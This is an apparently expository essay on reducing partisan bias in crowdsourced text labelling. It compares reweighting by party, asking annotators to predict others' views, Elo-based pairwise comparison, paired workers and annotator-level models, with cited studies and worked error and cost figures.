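Suppose a team wants the average reading of a population that is half Democrats and half Republicans. It can pay five annotators per text, drawn from a pool that is 66% Democrats and 34% Republicans. The table shows each method's typical error, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Jakobsen and colleagues published for Experiment 1.

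| Method | Democratic-stance arguments | Republican-stance arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgements, plain average | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Own judgements, reweighted within each text | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Own judgements, adjusted by the average gap | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Own judgements, three from one party and two from the other | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Predictions, plain average | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Reweighting makes the labels slightly worse. The unbalanced pool shifts the plain average by only 0.02, far less than the error from having just five annotators per text. Reweighting removes most of that shift but gives too much influence to the one or two Republicans on a typical panel. It can't help with the 13% of texts whose five annotators all belong to the same party. With panels of this size, reweighting improves the labels only when the partisan gap is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations of the ratings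 within a party. In the experiments, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

Predictions do better on both kinds of argument, although calibrating the annotators' own judgements would shrink their lead.

Accounting for cost doesn't change the ranking. At 25 seconds per answer, labelling 2,000 texts takes about 69 hours whichever question the team asks. A pilot to check the predictions takes another 15 hours, and the team could hire a sixth annotator for every text for roughly the same money. Six people's own judgements would have typical errors of 0.12 and 0.14, so five people's predictions would still be more accurate. The pilot would also show that predictions for the Democratic-stance arguments are too low. Adding the shortfall back would reduce their error to 0.07 at best.

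Asking annotators for their own judgements becomes the better method if the team wants the average rating of the whole dataset instead of a label for each text. Over 1,000 Democratic-stance arguments, the random errors almost cancel, leaving the plain average of own judgements about 0.02 too high and the average prediction 0.09 too low. The team can remove the 0.02 by giving every Democrat's label a weight of 0.76 and every Republican's a weight of 1.47, so that the two parties count equally. The uneven weights reduce precision about as much as discarding a tenth of the labels, which hardly matters with 5,000 of them. A social scientist who wants to know whether comments became more hateful over a year should therefore collect own judgements and reweight them.

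### Comparing texts in pairs

Two annotators may agree that one comment is nastier than another and still disagree about whether either is hateful. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri et al., 2023) proposes showing annotators two texts and asking which has more of the quality being labelled. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, then turns the answers into scores.

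Every text starts with the same score. Before each comparison, the system calculates the chance that annotators will pick text A over text B:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

Afterwards it updates A's score:

new score = old score + k·(actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k = 32, a text that beats another with the same score gains 16 points. A text that is 400 points ahead has an expected result of 0.91, so it gains about 3 points if the annotator picks it and loses about 29 if the annotator picks the other text.

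Narimanzadeh and colleagues distinguish two reasons why annotators disagree, and asking which of two comments is more hateful removes only the first. The first is that people may have different thresholds. For example, a Democrat may call a comment hateful when it reaches 0.4 on some private scale, and a Republican only when it reaches 0.6. They would disagree about a comment at 0.5, but both would say it is less hateful than a comment at 0.7. The second is that people may give different weight to features of the text, such as profanity or the group it mentions.

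In the offensiveness ratings that Sap and colleagues collected, conservatives rated anti-Black posts lower than liberals did and vulgar posts higher. Annotators asked to pick the more offensive of an anti-Black post and a vulgar one would still be likely to choose along political lines.

The argument task has the same problem. In Experiment 1, Democrats rated the Democratic-stance arguments 0.28 higher than the Republican-stance ones, and Republicans rated them only 0.06 higher. If individual ratings vary independently around those averages, about 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans would pick the Democratic-stance text from a pair with one text from each side. Comparing only texts that take the same side would cancel much of the partisan lean, but the team would then have two separate rankings that it couldn't combine.

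The evidence that comparisons produce better labels comes from simulated annotators. In most conditions with subjective disagreement, comparisons gave higher F1 scores than majority voting. They also did less to inflate biases that many annotators share. With majority voting, if every Democrat in the 66% Democratic pool would call a comment hateful and no Republican would, a five-person panel would label it hateful 78% of the time.

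The simulated texts were centred on the dividing line between the two classes, so roughly half belonged in each. This suits Elo scores, which show only whether a text is above or below average. In a real comment section where 5% of comments are hateful, using the average as the cut-off would label far too many comments as hateful. The team would have to ask people directly about some of the texts to find the right cut-off, and annotators from different parties might disagree about those texts.

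Comparing every pair in a set of 1,000 texts would take 499,500 comparisons. Narimanzadeh and colleagues show that comparing random pairs is enough, and that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of texts. A set of 10,000 texts therefore needs about 13 times as many comparisons as a set of 1,000, instead of 100 times as many. Each comparison requires reading two texts, so the method suits short comments better than long arguments.

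### Making workers accountable to one another

*PairWise* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which two people label political content side by side. They see the same post and each other's mouse movements, answers and profiles, which can include political affiliation. They decide whether the post is political, choose the guideline that supports their decision and write a short explanation. The idea comes from psychological research suggesting that people judge less one-sidedly when they have to answer to somebody they can identify and whose authority they accept.

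The planned experiment compared three social designs with a remedy that didn't involve a partner, and varied whether workers knew each other's politics. The paper appeared while that experiment was still in progress, so it includes no evidence that these designs reduce bias.

The shared screen could also create new errors. Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that workers' judgements can shift towards those of other workers when they see them, and that people may answer wrongly because somebody will examine their work. A Republican who copies a Democrat's label closes the partisan gap without improving the label. Copying also wastes money, because if the errors of two workers have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 1.3 independent workers.

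In *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin studied interactions between workers with different views. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues summarise the result as a sign that exposure to diverse perspectives may reduce some biases. A team trying this should record each worker's answer before showing anybody else's. It can then see whether discussion changed both workers' answers or only one's, and it still has the original judgements if the discussion goes badly. In a pool that is 66% Democratic, random pairing puts a Democrat with a Republican only 45% of the time, so the software would have to pair workers from opposite parties.

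### Workers with strong opinions

Party is only a rough guide to what somebody thinks about abortion or the minimum wage. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju propose measuring the opinion itself. Workers read guidelines and label statements on ten controversial topics as "biased" or "neutral". Each topic has two statements on each side. The workers then rate their agreement with a central claim, such as "Abortion should be legal", on a five-point scale. If workers who oppose abortion call an anti-abortion statement neutral more often than other workers do, their opinions are affecting their labels.

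Thebault-Spieker and colleagues describe a larger study that the same researchers ran in 2019. Workers with stronger opinions were more likely to give biased labels. The researchers also explored three remedies: reminding workers that they might be biased, giving them personalised nudges, and asking them what others would say, which is close to asking for a prediction.

Reminding annotators to set aside their preferences probably won't do much by itself. Narimanzadeh and colleagues warn that explicit prompts can fail because the biases are deeply rooted, and agreement was low in the media bias study that gave annotators this instruction. But a reminder is so easy to add that a team may as well give one to a random half of its pilot annotators and compare the partisan gaps in the two halves.

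Hube and colleagues also suggest discounting the labels of strongly biased workers. This can backfire if the team judges workers' bias by how strong their opinions are. In an earlier study they describe, self-declared moderates saw less bias in political statements than other workers, while conservatives saw more bias, both liberal and conservative. Keeping only the moderates would have changed the labels without necessarily making them more accurate.

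People with strong political opinions can also be good annotators. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* combines a survey with data from Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts. More politically motivated users flagged more posts and showed more political bias, but they were at least as good at telling which posts deserved a flag. A panel that balances people with strong opinions on both sides keeps these skilled annotators.

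### Training on each party's labels

All the remedies so far produce one label per text. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) argues that merging labels by vote or average overlooks the social side of subjective judgements, and that datasets should keep each annotator's labels.

Merging annotators' labels matters because models learn from the merged labels. *Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* found that ordinary models scored higher against the merged labels than against individual workers' labels, so their output favoured the majority's opinion. It also found that only 0.09% of workers agreed with the majority about every comment they labelled, after the researchers had removed 50 spammers. This second finding is less useful because the test is very strict. Someone who agrees with the majority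 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of agreeing on all of 50 comments.

A model can keep the labels separate by using one shared text encoder with a different output for each annotator or party. To get a balanced label, the team averages the Democratic and Republican outputs with equal weight. The model can estimate a Republican label even for a comment that only Democrats labelled. The *Hope vs. Hate* models suggest that such outputs can capture real partisan differences in how people read comments.

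If the team needs only the balanced label, it can train an ordinary model and weight the two parties' labels by 0.76 and 1.47, as in the example above. Noise in individual labels does less harm here than when a team uses each label by itself, because the model learns from thousands of texts at once.

The same reasoning weakens the case for training on predictions, because their low variance matters less as the training set grows. A model trained on scores that are 0.09 too low for one kind of argument will still learn to score those arguments too low.

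Nobody appears to have trained a text classifier on partisans' predictions of others' judgements. The closest case is the 2022 image study, in which annotators considered how 100 crowd workers might respond and researchers trained image classifiers on the resulting labels. People rarely disagree along party lines about which objects are in a photograph, so that study can't show whether training on predictions would make a model less partisan.

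### Matching the remedy to the project

For training data, or for an average over many texts, a team should collect annotators' own judgements, record each annotator's party and reweight the labels by party. If age or education turns out to matter more, the team can reweight the same labels by that instead, which it couldn't do with predictions of how a population of half Democrats and half Republicans would judge the texts.

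The case for asking for predictions is strongest when someone will use each label separately (such as a content moderator deciding about individual comments), the budget covers five or fewer people per text, and a pilot has shown that the systematic error is small or easy to correct. With ten or more people per text, it is usually safer to recruit equal numbers from each party and ask for their own judgements.

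If the pool contains hardly any Republicans, there are too few Republican labels to reweight. The team can instead pay for a small balanced pilot, estimate the partisan gap for each kind of text, and use it to adjust the Democrats' labels. It can also test the Democrats' predictions against the pilot, then choose whichever method comes closer to the balanced average.

Pairwise comparison is worth trying when Democrats and Republicans rank texts in much the same order but have different thresholds for applying a label. A team can check this in its pilot by ranking the texts once by Democrats' average ratings and once by Republicans'. If the two rankings differ no more than rankings from two random halves of the same party, the disagreement is mostly about thresholds.
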